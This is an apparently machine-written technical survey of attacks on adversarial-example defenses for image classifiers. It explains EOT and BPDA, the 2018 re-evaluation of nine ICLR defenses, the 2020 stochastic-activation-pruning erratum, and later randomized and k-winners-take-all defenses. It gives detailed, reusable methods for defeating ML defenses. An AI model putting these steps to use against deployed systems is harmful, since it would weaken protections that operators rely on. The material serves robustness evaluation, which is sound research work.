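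*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomized defense of the same name, measured robust accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Every increase in draws lowered accuracy at every budget tested. Going from 5 to 20 lowered it by 5.8 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets between 4/255 and 8/255. At 1/255, going from 10 to 20 accounted for only 1.1 points of the decline. At 8/255, the same increase still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 draws would have overstated the defense's robustness by at least that much. A tester can avoid this by increasing the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

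### Fresh draws at every step

Drawing new transformations at each step of the attack limits the effect of an unlucky set to that step. Reusing one set of n transformations throughout would save effort, but in the two-slope example, about 5% of sets of ten draws have a negative mean, and an attacker who reused one of these would move the pixel the wrong way at every step.

With real images, the attack can also overfit. The attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values, and so can find a perturbation that works for a few fixed transformations but fails for most others, just as a network can memorize a small training set and do badly on new examples. The loss on the fixed set is low, so the attacker notices the failure only by testing on newly drawn transformations. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers of the random-resizing defense had overfitted their attack to a small fixed set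 of patterns and concluded too early that the defense worked.

Reusing some draws from the previous step is a reasonable compromise when new ones take a long time to compute. For this reason, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues reused up to 32 of the 40 poses they averaged over at each step for the simulated objects. At least eight poses were new each time, so every step still included views the attack had not yet been fitted to.

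### Combining EOT with BPDA

Many defenses are both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker needs both techniques. Given an original image x with label y, the combined attack proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps N and a number of draws n. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Draw n new sets of random numbers. Run the current image through the real defense once with each set to get n processed images, z₁ to zₙ.
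3. Run each zᵢ through the classifier, compute the loss, and backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to zᵢ.
4. Carry each gradient back through the defense to the original pixels. Use exact slopes for the differentiable parts and the substitute's slopes for the rest, with the same random numbers as in step 2.
5. Average the n gradients to get g.
6. Take a PGD step along g, so that x′ becomes Π(x′ + α · sign(g)).
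7. Repeat from step 2 until N steps are complete, then test the final image on new random draws.

Steps 2 and 4 must use the same random numbers because these determine which original pixel affected which processed pixel. For example, if the defense shifted the image three pixels to the right, the gradient must move three pixels back to the left. If the identity replaces the whole defense in the backward pass, g is the average of the classifier's gradients at the processed images.

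Exact slopes can matter even for a simple random step. For the defense that drops random pixels and fills them in, Tramèr and colleagues suggest using BPDA only for the filling-in, because dropping pixels is differentiable, with a slope of 0 for dropped pixels and 1 for kept ones. Treating the drop as the identity would give every pixel a slope of 1, so the attacker would get a direction for pixels that had no effect on that run.

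For each image, the attack runs the defense N × n times, with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier each time. If one run of the defense takes K network evaluations, the forward passes through the defense take N × n × K evaluations. Exact gradients also require a backward pass through those K evaluations in each run, but treating the defense as the identity on the backward pass avoids this. Each random restart repeats all of this computation.

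Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used 200 steps with 20 draws per step on CIFAR-10, so each image needed 4,000 gradients instead of the 200 that plain PGD would use. Because this took so much computation, they tested on only 512 images. A graphics processor can compute several draws in parallel, but only if they fit in its memory. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ten draws did not fit, which explains why they were so much slower than five.

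If attacking a defense takes a lot of computation, the defense is harder to test, but this doesn't make it more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that limits on an attacker's computing power are not meaningful, because a defense is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

Expectation over transformation takes little work to program. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018) includes a wrapper that replaces a classifier's predictions and gradients with averages over a chosen number of random transformations. Any gradient attack in the toolbox can then use the wrapped classifier.

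### One random prediction or the average of many

A random defense can give different labels to the same image, so a tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose an unaltered image gets a wrong label in 5% of runs. If an attacker checks one prediction after each of 50 steps and stops at the first mistake, the attack will appear to succeed with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even if it has no effect.

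Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, avoid this problem by changing the defense. They define the classifier's output as F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where T is the random transformation and f gives the network's scores for each label before it converts them into probabilities. F is deterministic even though T is random, so each image has one label. In practice, the defender approximates F by averaging the scores over a finite number of runs, then picks the label with the highest average. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct with about 150.

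Their attack therefore uses fewer draws to search for an adversarial image than to check it. Each of its 50 steps uses 15 draws to compute a gradient with BPDA and EOT. If the average of those 15 gives a wrong label, the attack runs the defense another 150 times and counts a success only if the average over this larger set also gives a wrong label. Each draw involves 1,500 updates to the image, so the search alone takes more than 1.1 million updates per image. One evaluation of the full CIFAR-10 test set took about two and a half days on four graphics processors. The attack reached full strength with 20 to 30 draws, so using 15 made the defense look slightly stronger than it was, although five random restarts probably offset some of this.

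An attack on F also uses a slightly different gradient. Hill and colleagues average the scores and then compute one loss, while Sun and colleagues compute a loss for each draw and then average the gradients. The results differ because cross-entropy is a curved function. If two draws give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of their losses is about 1.20, but the loss of their average probability, 0.5, is about 0.69. Averaging the outputs first matches a defense that averages its predictions, while averaging the losses matches one that makes a single prediction.

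For a defense that makes a single prediction, a fair way to test an attack is to fix the finished image and measure how often new runs misclassify it. Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if all ten runs were wrong. This rules out lucky successes but can hide serious weaknesses, since an image misclassified in 80% of runs would pass only about 11% of the time.

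EOT finds a perturbation that works against the defense on average, but the image is then classified by a single random version of it. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack. They studied purification with a diffusion model, a generative model that adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. It fell to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random numbers. Perturbations from EOT had an average correlation of only 0.17 with perturbations made for one fixed set of random numbers, compared with 0.08 between perturbations made for two different fixed sets.

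Liu and Wei conclude that the randomness causes gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. But the 23.7% accuracy is for an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance, which the usual white-box rules do not allow. Part of the gap may be real protection against an attacker who gets one attempt, though it would shrink if the attacker could submit the same image repeatedly. The rest may come from using too few draws or steps. The three accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell how much each cause contributes.

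## Which defenses did the two tools defeat in 2018?

For its 2018 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine. They left out two defenses that came with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. Because they didn't pick easy targets, their results give a fair picture of the defenses that reviewers were accepting at the time.

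Each attack used the same norm and budget for which the defense's designers had claimed robustness. An attack that exceeds those limits can often fool a defense, but it doesn't disprove the designers' claim. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attackers used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet they used 1,000 random images and aimed for a randomly chosen label, because counting any wrong label would include minor errors such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. Each attack ran until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

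The attackers wrote their own copies of the defenses, and a faulty copy can be easier to break than the original. According to Carlini's (2018) slides for a talk on the work, the team first reproduced the designers' results using the designers' weaker attacks, then showed the designers its findings. Despite these precautions, the team missed one serious error in its copy of a defense called stochastic activation pruning.

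Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. By the attackers' count, six of the seven fell completely and one partly.

| Defense | Data and budget | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after the attack | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
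| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | over 60% | 0% | EOT, BPDA or both |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 76.7% (at about 0.016) | 0%, corrected to 0.1% in 2020 | EOT, then BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% (at about 0.039) | 0% | EOT |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | (a detector) | 5% | neither |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
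| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | over 95% | 55% | BPDA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | claim held | 47% | neither |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | claim held | 15% | neither |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets in the table are root-mean-square changes, meaning the square root of the average squared change to each pixel value. The attacks only partly defeated Defense-GAN, which, like PixelDefend, rebuilds the image with a generative model. The two defenses they did not defeat both use adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples.

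### Five ways to transform an image

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. They expected a median filter to be a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They tested five transformations, which Athalye and colleagues attacked with EOT, BPDA or both.

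- Cropping and rescaling cuts 30 random squares of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions. Cropping and enlarging both have exact slopes, so EOT was enough.
- Bit-depth reduction stores each color value in 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels. The attackers used BPDA with the identity as the substitute.
- JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100, fell to the same attack.
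- Total variance minimization drops each pixel with probability one half and then looks for a simple image that agrees with the pixels it kept. "Simple" means a low total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. The attackers needed EOT for the random choice of pixels and BPDA for the reconstruction.
- Image quilting replaces every small patch of the image with a similar patch from a database of one million, all cut from unaltered photographs. In its random form it picks one of the ten most similar patches, and it then cuts the overlapping patches along lines that hide the seams. This also took both EOT and BPDA.

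Quilting looks like the hardest of these defenses to attack, but an attacker can still influence which clean patches it selects. The finished image contains only pixels from clean photographs, and Guo and colleagues expected the search for the best seams to complicate any differentiable approximation. However, a small change to an input patch can make a different patch in the database the nearest one, which changes the image the classifier receives. Because the quilted image resembles the original, approximating quilting with the identity function gives a rough idea of which changes will push the selection in a useful direction.

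Rounding can enlarge a perturbation. Suppose bit-depth reduction rounds each value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, which are 1/7 (about 0.143) apart, and the image's values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. An attacker who may move every value by 0.005 can push about 7% of them across a rounding boundary, because each of the seven boundaries has a window 0.01 wide around it. Those values each jump by 0.143, so the root-mean-square change after rounding is 0.143 × √0.07, or about 0.038, which is more than seven times the change the attacker made. Rounding erases the changes to the other 93% of values, which is why it works against an attacker who doesn't know about it but fails against one who aims for the boundaries.

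The strongest of these defenses had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget in the original study. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then reduced the accuracy to 0% with an attack that made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time.

That smallest budget needs a correction. Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation by its length relative to the image, ‖x′ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and the budget in question is 0.01 on this scale. In their text, Athalye and colleagues equate it with a root-mean-square change of 0.05, but their table of results prints 0.005. The version that Athalye and colleagues published in the conference proceedings contains the same conflict. Dividing both lengths by the square root of the number of pixel values shows which figure is possible:

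root-mean-square change = 0.01 × root-mean-square pixel value.

Pixel values never exceed 1, so the change cannot exceed 0.01, and the 0.05 in the text is probably a misplaced decimal point. For an image whose root-mean-square value is about one half, the change is 0.005, as in the table. The correct budget is therefore a tenth of the one in the text, which makes the attack more impressive.

A more substantial objection is that the white-box attack in the case study assumed more knowledge than any attacker in the original experiments had. Guo and colleagues tested in what they called gray-box and black-box settings, and even the gray-box attacker, who had the network and its weights, did not know that the images would be transformed. The designers told Athalye and colleagues that the defense might hold up better if the attacker lacked complete information about the quilting process. This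 is plausible, for instance if the patch database stays secret, but the case study did not test it. However, Guo and colleagues had said they wanted their defense to work against an attacker with information about it, and had cited Kerckhoffs' principle in criticizing other defenses. They left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work.

Athalye and colleagues broke the transformations one at a time, but Guo and colleagues got their best black-box results, about 71% accuracy, by combining cropping, total variance minimization and quilting. For combinations, Athalye and colleagues relied on earlier work that found an ensemble of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

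Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) later confirmed part of the result in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. They attacked cropping and rescaling along with two other randomized defenses, one of them their own, and BPDA and EOT defeated all three. The attacks needed more steps or larger perturbations when the defenses used more randomness. Sharad and colleagues suggest that such defenses might still be useful where an attacker has to work in real time or under tight limits.

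### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported raising the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known from 50.00% to 79.16%. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of l digits, where digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop the network from responding nearly linearly to pixel values, behavior that causes adversarial examples according to one theory.

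The digits have no useful gradient, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that searches over the digits. They used it both to test the network and to train it.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit with a ramp:

r(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their paper states that rounding these values down recovers the original code, but they should be rounded up, which gives 1111110000. Rounding down would give ten zeros for any pixel value, because all the values are below 1. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the slopes of the ramp.

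Ramp k has a slope of 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 if it is smaller. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is the sum of the network's slopes for all the digits that are 1, which for 0.66 are the first six. If the sum is negative, the attack lowers the pixel, which may switch off digit 6. If it is positive, the attack raises the pixel, which may switch on digit 7, although the sum does not include the network's slope for digit 7. Using the substitute therefore amounts to assuming that the next digit affects the network in the same way as the ones below it.

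Few of the digits can change. Within a budget of 0.031, a pixel at 0.66 can only move between 0.629 and 0.691, which doesn't change its code. If pixel values are evenly spread, slightly more than half of them are close enough to one of the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 to flip a digit. The attacker can still change the codes of well over a thousand of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

The attack built by thermometer encoding's designers reduced the accuracy of an encoded network without adversarial training to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 1% at half that ε and to 0% at the full ε, no better than a network without the encoding. The designers also trained an encoded network on examples from their own attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy against that attack, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA.

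Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47% robust accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding lowered robust accuracy by 17 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues attribute the drop to the training examples, because a network learns to resist the attack it trains against and the designers' attack was weak. If so, a thermometer-encoded network trained on BPDA examples might do better than 30%, but the case study did not include one.

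The original evaluation already showed one of the warning signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) puts the randomness inside the network. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers called activations. The defense randomly sets some of them to zero, with large ones more likely to be kept, and scales up the rest to compensate. The network doesn't need to be retrained.

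For a layer with activations h₁ to hₘ, the defense makes r draws with replacement. Each draw selects activation j with probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hᵢ|. The activation survives if at least one draw selects it, which happens with probability

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The defense divides each surviving activation hⱼ by its survival probability qⱼ and sets the others to 0, so the average over many runs is the original hⱼ. For example, in a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the selection probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With four draws, the survival probabilities are about 0.87, 0.76, 0.59 and 0.34. When the smallest activation survives, it grows from 1 to about 2.9.

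Athalye and colleagues described Dhillon and colleagues' evaluation as a single gradient step, but the March 2018 version of the Dhillon paper includes an iterative attack that averages ten random runs at each step, as EOT would. At a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 0.016), this attack reduced accuracy to 76.7%. An attack using gradients from the original network, without any pruning, reduced it to 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the gap to noise and the amount of computation in the iterative attack on the pruned network. In hindsight, the gap was another warning sign, because an attack that didn't account for the defense had worked better than one that did.

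Athalye and colleagues also averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step, and they fixed a numerical fault in which dividing by survival probabilities close to 0 made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Under a stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the input in all ten of ten runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

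Dhillon, the defense's first author, and Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They found that the 2018 attack had targeted a weakened version of the defense. The designers classify each image by averaging the outputs of many random runs, but the attacked version used a single run. A single run is less accurate on ordinary images, so the attackers had doubled the number of draws per layer to match the published accuracy of about 83%. In the four-activation example, going from four draws to eight raises the survival probabilities to about 0.98, 0.94, 0.83 and 0.57. With much less pruning, the defense has much less effect.

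The 2018 attack stopped working once Dhillon and Carlini restored the original number of draws and averaged 100 runs per image. After more than 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen label less than half the time at ε = 0.031, and the defense kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Ten draws per step, which had seemed sufficient in 2018, were enough only against the weakened copy.

Adversarial images generated on the original, unpruned network worked better and were classified as the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time. This result suggested a BPDA attack, which runs the defense with pruning on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if there were no pruning. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

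The unpruned network probably makes a good substitute because the defense preserves the average of each activation. If the network were linear, its average output under pruning would equal its output without pruning, so one backward pass would give the gradient of the average with no sampling noise. Real networks aren't linear, but the result shows the approximation was close enough. Using the unpruned network for the backward pass also avoids the divisions by small probabilities that had caused problems in 2018.

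The conclusion about the defense still held, but the evidence for it changed, as did the tool that deserves credit. For two years, the best-known attack on this defense did not work against the version its designers had specified. Dhillon and Carlini note that they could find the error only because both teams had released their code, and that the attackers should have suspected a problem when they needed a different number of draws. Carlini, who wrote the faulty copy of the defense, took sole responsibility for the error.

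### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) randomizes the input without changing the network. The defense resizes each image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image of width w fits into the frame in (331 − w + 1)² positions, which gives 12,528 possible patterns across all widths.

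Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense finished second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition that ran 156 attacks against every entry. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. But the competition measured resistance to attacks submitted by other contestants, not to an attack designed to defeat random resizing.

Xie and colleagues recognized that the strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account at once. They ruled it out as "computationally impossible" because it would take an extremely long time and might never converge. Instead, they tested an attack on 21 fixed patterns, with five sizes and up to five positions for each size.

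On Inception-v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, badly overfitted to the 21 patterns. It cut accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns, but accuracy on newly drawn patterns was still 62.9%. The 32.8% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues quote for the designers' strongest attack came from the one-step fast gradient sign method at a budget of 10/255. That attack hardly overfitted, since it left nearly the same accuracy on the fixed patterns, 30.4%, but one step was too crude to fool the network on the remaining images.

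EOT only needs an estimate of the average gradient at each step, which it gets from a random sample of the patterns. With 30 draws per step, 1,000 steps take 30,000 gradients per image. They would take no more if there were 12 million patterns with equally varied gradients, because the error of the estimate does not depend on the total number of patterns. The attack was supposed to be impossible on the assumption that the attacker must process every pattern at every step, which would take about 12.5 million gradients per image over 1,000 steps.

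It was reasonable to worry that the attack would not converge, because there might have been no perturbation within the budget that could fool the classifier under every pattern, and only an experiment could settle that. But the patterns are fairly similar. The largest picture is about 10% wider than the smallest, and the offset shifts it by at most 32 pixels. The printed turtle had already fooled a classifier under much larger changes of angle, distance and lighting, though with a more visible perturbation.

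Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and attacked at ε = 0.031, a smaller budget than the one that produced the 32.8%. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for every image, even under the ten-out-of-ten test. They tested the randomization on an ordinarily trained network. Xie and colleagues had obtained their best results, such as 86.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack on 21 patterns, with an adversarially trained network. Any robustness left when randomization is combined with adversarial training could come from the training alone.

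### A detector that fell without either tool

The remaining defense in this group tries to recognize adversarial examples, not to classify them correctly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how the images in a sample of normal data are arranged around a new image. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest of them, in order, the estimated dimensionality is

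−1 / ( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ) ).

The estimate is large when all k neighbors are at nearly the same distance. Ma and colleagues found that it was larger for adversarial examples than for normal images. They computed it at every layer of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. On CIFAR-10, this detector gave a random adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack a higher score than a random normal or noisy image about 99% of the time. They also tried an adaptive attack that penalized high estimates, but the attack failed on every image they tested.

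That attack's gradient was misleading. As the image changes, different images become its nearest neighbors, so the gradient of the distances to the current neighbors does not show how to lower the score. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and attacked the classifier alone, searching for images it would mislabel with high confidence rather than images just across the decision boundary. At ε = 0.015, this reduced accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. Their table lists 5% accuracy for a larger perturbation budget, but a larger budget cannot make an ideal attack weaker, so 2% is the better estimate.

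The detector thus failed against a zero-knowledge attacker, the weakest kind. Its designers replied that they had never intended it as a defense. Their paper describes it as a way to study adversarial examples and leaves variations in attack confidence to future work. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training the detector on high-confidence examples would help. Trained on a mixture of five confidence levels, it caught fewer than 45% of the adversarial examples at every level on CIFAR-10, including the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples. A detector trained on those examples alone had caught 89% of them.

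## When does the substitute gradient point the wrong way?

Reich's comparison of JPEG substitutes showed that the substitute whose output is closest to JPEG's does not always give the strongest attack. In the worst case, the substitute's derivatives have the wrong sign.

### Close in value, far apart in slope

The function g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the identity, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. An attacker who wants to raise g and follows its exact slope will therefore start in the wrong direction nearly half the time.

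The identity's slope of 1 is wrong at almost every point, but it better predicts which moves will raise g. The wave repeats every 0.0063, so a budget of 0.031 covers about five waves on either side. The sine term can change by at most 0.02 between any two points, so increasing the input by more than 0.02 always raises g. The opposite mistake is to use a wavy function like g as the substitute, as the sine-wave version of JPEG does.

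A mirror flip causes the opposite problem. A classifier usually recognizes a mirrored photograph about as well as the original, so a defender could flip every image without losing much accuracy. Suppose the image is a row of four pixels and the loss has slopes (3, 0, 0, −1) with respect to the flipped row. The slopes with respect to the original row are then (−1, 0, 0, 3). An attacker who replaces the flip with the identity in the backward pass uses (3, 0, 0, −1), and so raises the first pixel by 0.01 and lowers the last by 0.01. The flip swaps these two changes, and the loss falls by 0.04.

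An attacker can differentiate a flip exactly, so they don't need BPDA for it. But the same error can occur whenever a defense moves pixels and the attacker treats the defense as the identity.

### The condition for a useful substitute

Let u be the true gradient and d the gradient that BPDA computes. For a small step size η, moving the image by η·d changes the loss by about η times the inner product of u and d. The step raises the loss if the inner product is positive, meaning that u and d are less than 90 degrees apart. d can therefore differ greatly from u and still raise the loss.

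PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of d, so its step points uphill when the sum of uᵢ · sign(dᵢ) over all pixels is positive. This happens when the pixels with the right sign have more total slope than the pixels with the wrong sign. For example, if u = (5, 1, 1) and d = (0.1, −1, −1), the ordinary inner product is −1.5, but the sign step still points uphill because it gains 5 from the first pixel and loses only 2 from the other two, whose signs are wrong.

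For a rounding step, u is zero, so the condition can't hold for any substitute. For the sine function, u is usually nonzero, but it describes how the loss changes over distances much smaller than the attack's moves. In both cases, the substitute gradient should be compared with a direction that raises the loss over the distance the attack covers. One such direction is the gradient of the loss averaged over a neighborhood of the image. This average is smooth even when the loss itself is flat between sudden jumps.

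### What the theory of straight-through training supports

*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar comparison to study training with hard thresholds, and describes BPDA as sharing the idea of the straight-through estimator. It analyzes a small network that applies the same weights w to several patches of random numbers, passes each result through a 0-or-1 threshold, and adds up the outputs using a second set of weights a. The correct answers come from a network of the same shape with weights w* and a*. The loss on any single example is flat in w almost everywhere, but the average loss over all possible inputs has a true gradient.

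They compared this gradient with the average straight-through gradient for three substitutes: the identity, a ramp that is flat below 0 (the ReLU function), and a ramp that is flat below 0 and above 1 (the clipped ReLU). For the identity, the inner product of the two gradients is

sin θ · (a · a*)² / ( (2π)^(3/2) · ‖w‖ )

where θ is the angle between w and w*. This is never negative. For the ReLU it is half as large, and for the clipped ReLU it is also never negative.

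The identity scores better than the ReLU on this quantity, but Yin and colleagues proved that training with either ramp settles at a critical point of the loss, while training with the identity can fail to settle near certain local minima. Close to such a minimum, the gradient from the identity keeps its length but becomes nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The inner product shrinks toward zero while the steps stay long, so the loss starts to rise.

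The same thing happened in a larger, 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with activations rounded to 4 bits. Accuracy reached 91.24% with the clipped ReLU as the substitute, 86.59% with the ReLU and 54.16% with the identity. When the researchers started from good weights obtained with the ReLU and clipped ReLU and continued training with the identity, the training loss and error rate both rose within 20 passes through the data, even with a tiny learning rate. They attribute the clipped ReLU's success to the fact that it matches the real component at the extremes, where the output is constant and a slope of 1 is wrong at every scale.

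This instability matters less in an attack than in training, because an attacker can keep the best image found and ignore what happens afterward. The theory also doesn't directly describe an attack. It concerns changes to a network's weights, averaged over random inputs, while an attacker changes one image and keeps the weights fixed. The theory supports the positive inner product as a condition for progress, but doesn't guarantee that the inner product will be positive for any particular defense. Later work, such as *Beyond Discreteness* (2025), is also about training and concerns how many examples the estimator needs in networks with 1-bit values.

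Two studies of spiking networks, whose units emit all-or-nothing pulses, show how a substitute gradient can point the wrong way. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) compared substitute and true gradients in differentiable networks, where both can be computed, and found cases in which they had opposite signs. It also found that substitute gradients are not the gradients of any loss, so following them may not amount to gradient ascent on a fixed function. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found that the directions of the substitute and true gradients differ more in deeper networks, because each layer's substitute adds its own error. This error accumulates for an attacker who has to replace a step in every layer, but not for one who replaces a single preprocessor.

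### A defense designed to differ from its input

The identity substitute relies on g(x) ≈ x, so a defender might try to break that approximation. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, proposed that a preprocessor should leave the classifier's predictions unchanged, produce an output far from its input, and be both random and non-differentiable. They expected these properties to stop BPDA, EOT and the two combined.

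The researchers' preferred design has two stages. The first is feature distillation, a form of JPEG compression whose table of divisors suits a neural network better than a human eye. The second divides the image into a grid and randomly stretches or squeezes each cell by up to 15%, which shifts pixels from their original positions. The processed image differed from the original by about 0.19 on the researchers' measure of distance, compared with 0.03 for total variance minimization. Of 100 test images that the classifier got right without the defense, it still got 95 right with it.

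An attack using BPDA and EOT with 30 draws per step left accuracy at 58% and produced the attacker's chosen label for only 7% of images. The attack was allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.05, the figure printed in the text of the 2018 case study, where it is probably a misprint for 0.005. This is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, large enough that the attack's failure looks more like a problem with the gradients than like robustness.

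The grid stage resembles the mirror flip, since the identity sends each pixel's gradient back to the wrong place. But once the random numbers are drawn, the attacker knows where every pixel went and can send its gradient back to the right place, so only the compression needs a substitute. The identity works fairly well for that stage, even though the output is not close to the input. Feature distillation alone changed images by 0.13 on the same measure, and BPDA still reduced its accuracy to 10%.

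Qiu and colleagues attacked the stages separately, but in a weaker form. They applied EOT to the grid stage, left the compression out of the calculation, and tested each resulting image on the full defense. The attack succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 7,424. They called it impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. When the compression was applied three times in a row, the attack still succeeded on fewer than 50% of images after 10,000 rounds.

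The slow progress is weak evidence that the defense works, because the attack left the compression out of its forward pass and so could find images that survived it only by luck. The obvious next attack would run the real compression in the forward pass, treat it as the identity in the backward pass, and use exact gradients for the grid. Qiu and colleagues left attacks that account for the non-differentiable stage to future work.

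### Exact slopes on tiny plateaus

Some defenses have gradients that are correct but useless for steps of any practical size. A k-winners-take-all layer keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the activations are 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50. The layer outputs 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the third activation by 0.02, the output becomes 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0, and every later layer receives a very different signal.

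This defense uses such layers throughout the network to invalidate its gradients. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its reported robust accuracy was 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues began their re-evaluation with plain PGD, using 400 steps instead of the designers' 40 or fewer. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction. As the input changed by only 0.1%, the scores stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again. The exact gradient describes the slope of one plateau and carries no information about the jumps, which account for most of the change in the scores.

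The successful attack estimated a direction at each step from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation equal to the full perturbation budget of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without the special layers leaves accuracy above 40% on the same architecture, so adding the layers removed most of the benefit of that training. This probably happened because, as with thermometer encoding, the network was trained against an attack too weak to find its mistakes.

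Tramèr and colleagues describe this attack inconsistently, which makes it harder to reproduce. In the text, they propose estimating gradients from finite differences, which compare the loss at two separated points and divide by the distance. Their printed formula instead averages exact gradients over the random points. That average still misses every jump, as it did in the example of noise followed by rounding, while finite differences include the jumps. For the earlier defense that rounds to the nearest 0.25, the exact slope at 0.58 is zero, but the outputs at 0.48 and 0.68 are 0.50 and 0.75, which gives a slope of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. They later call their method a black-box attack, so they probably used finite differences.

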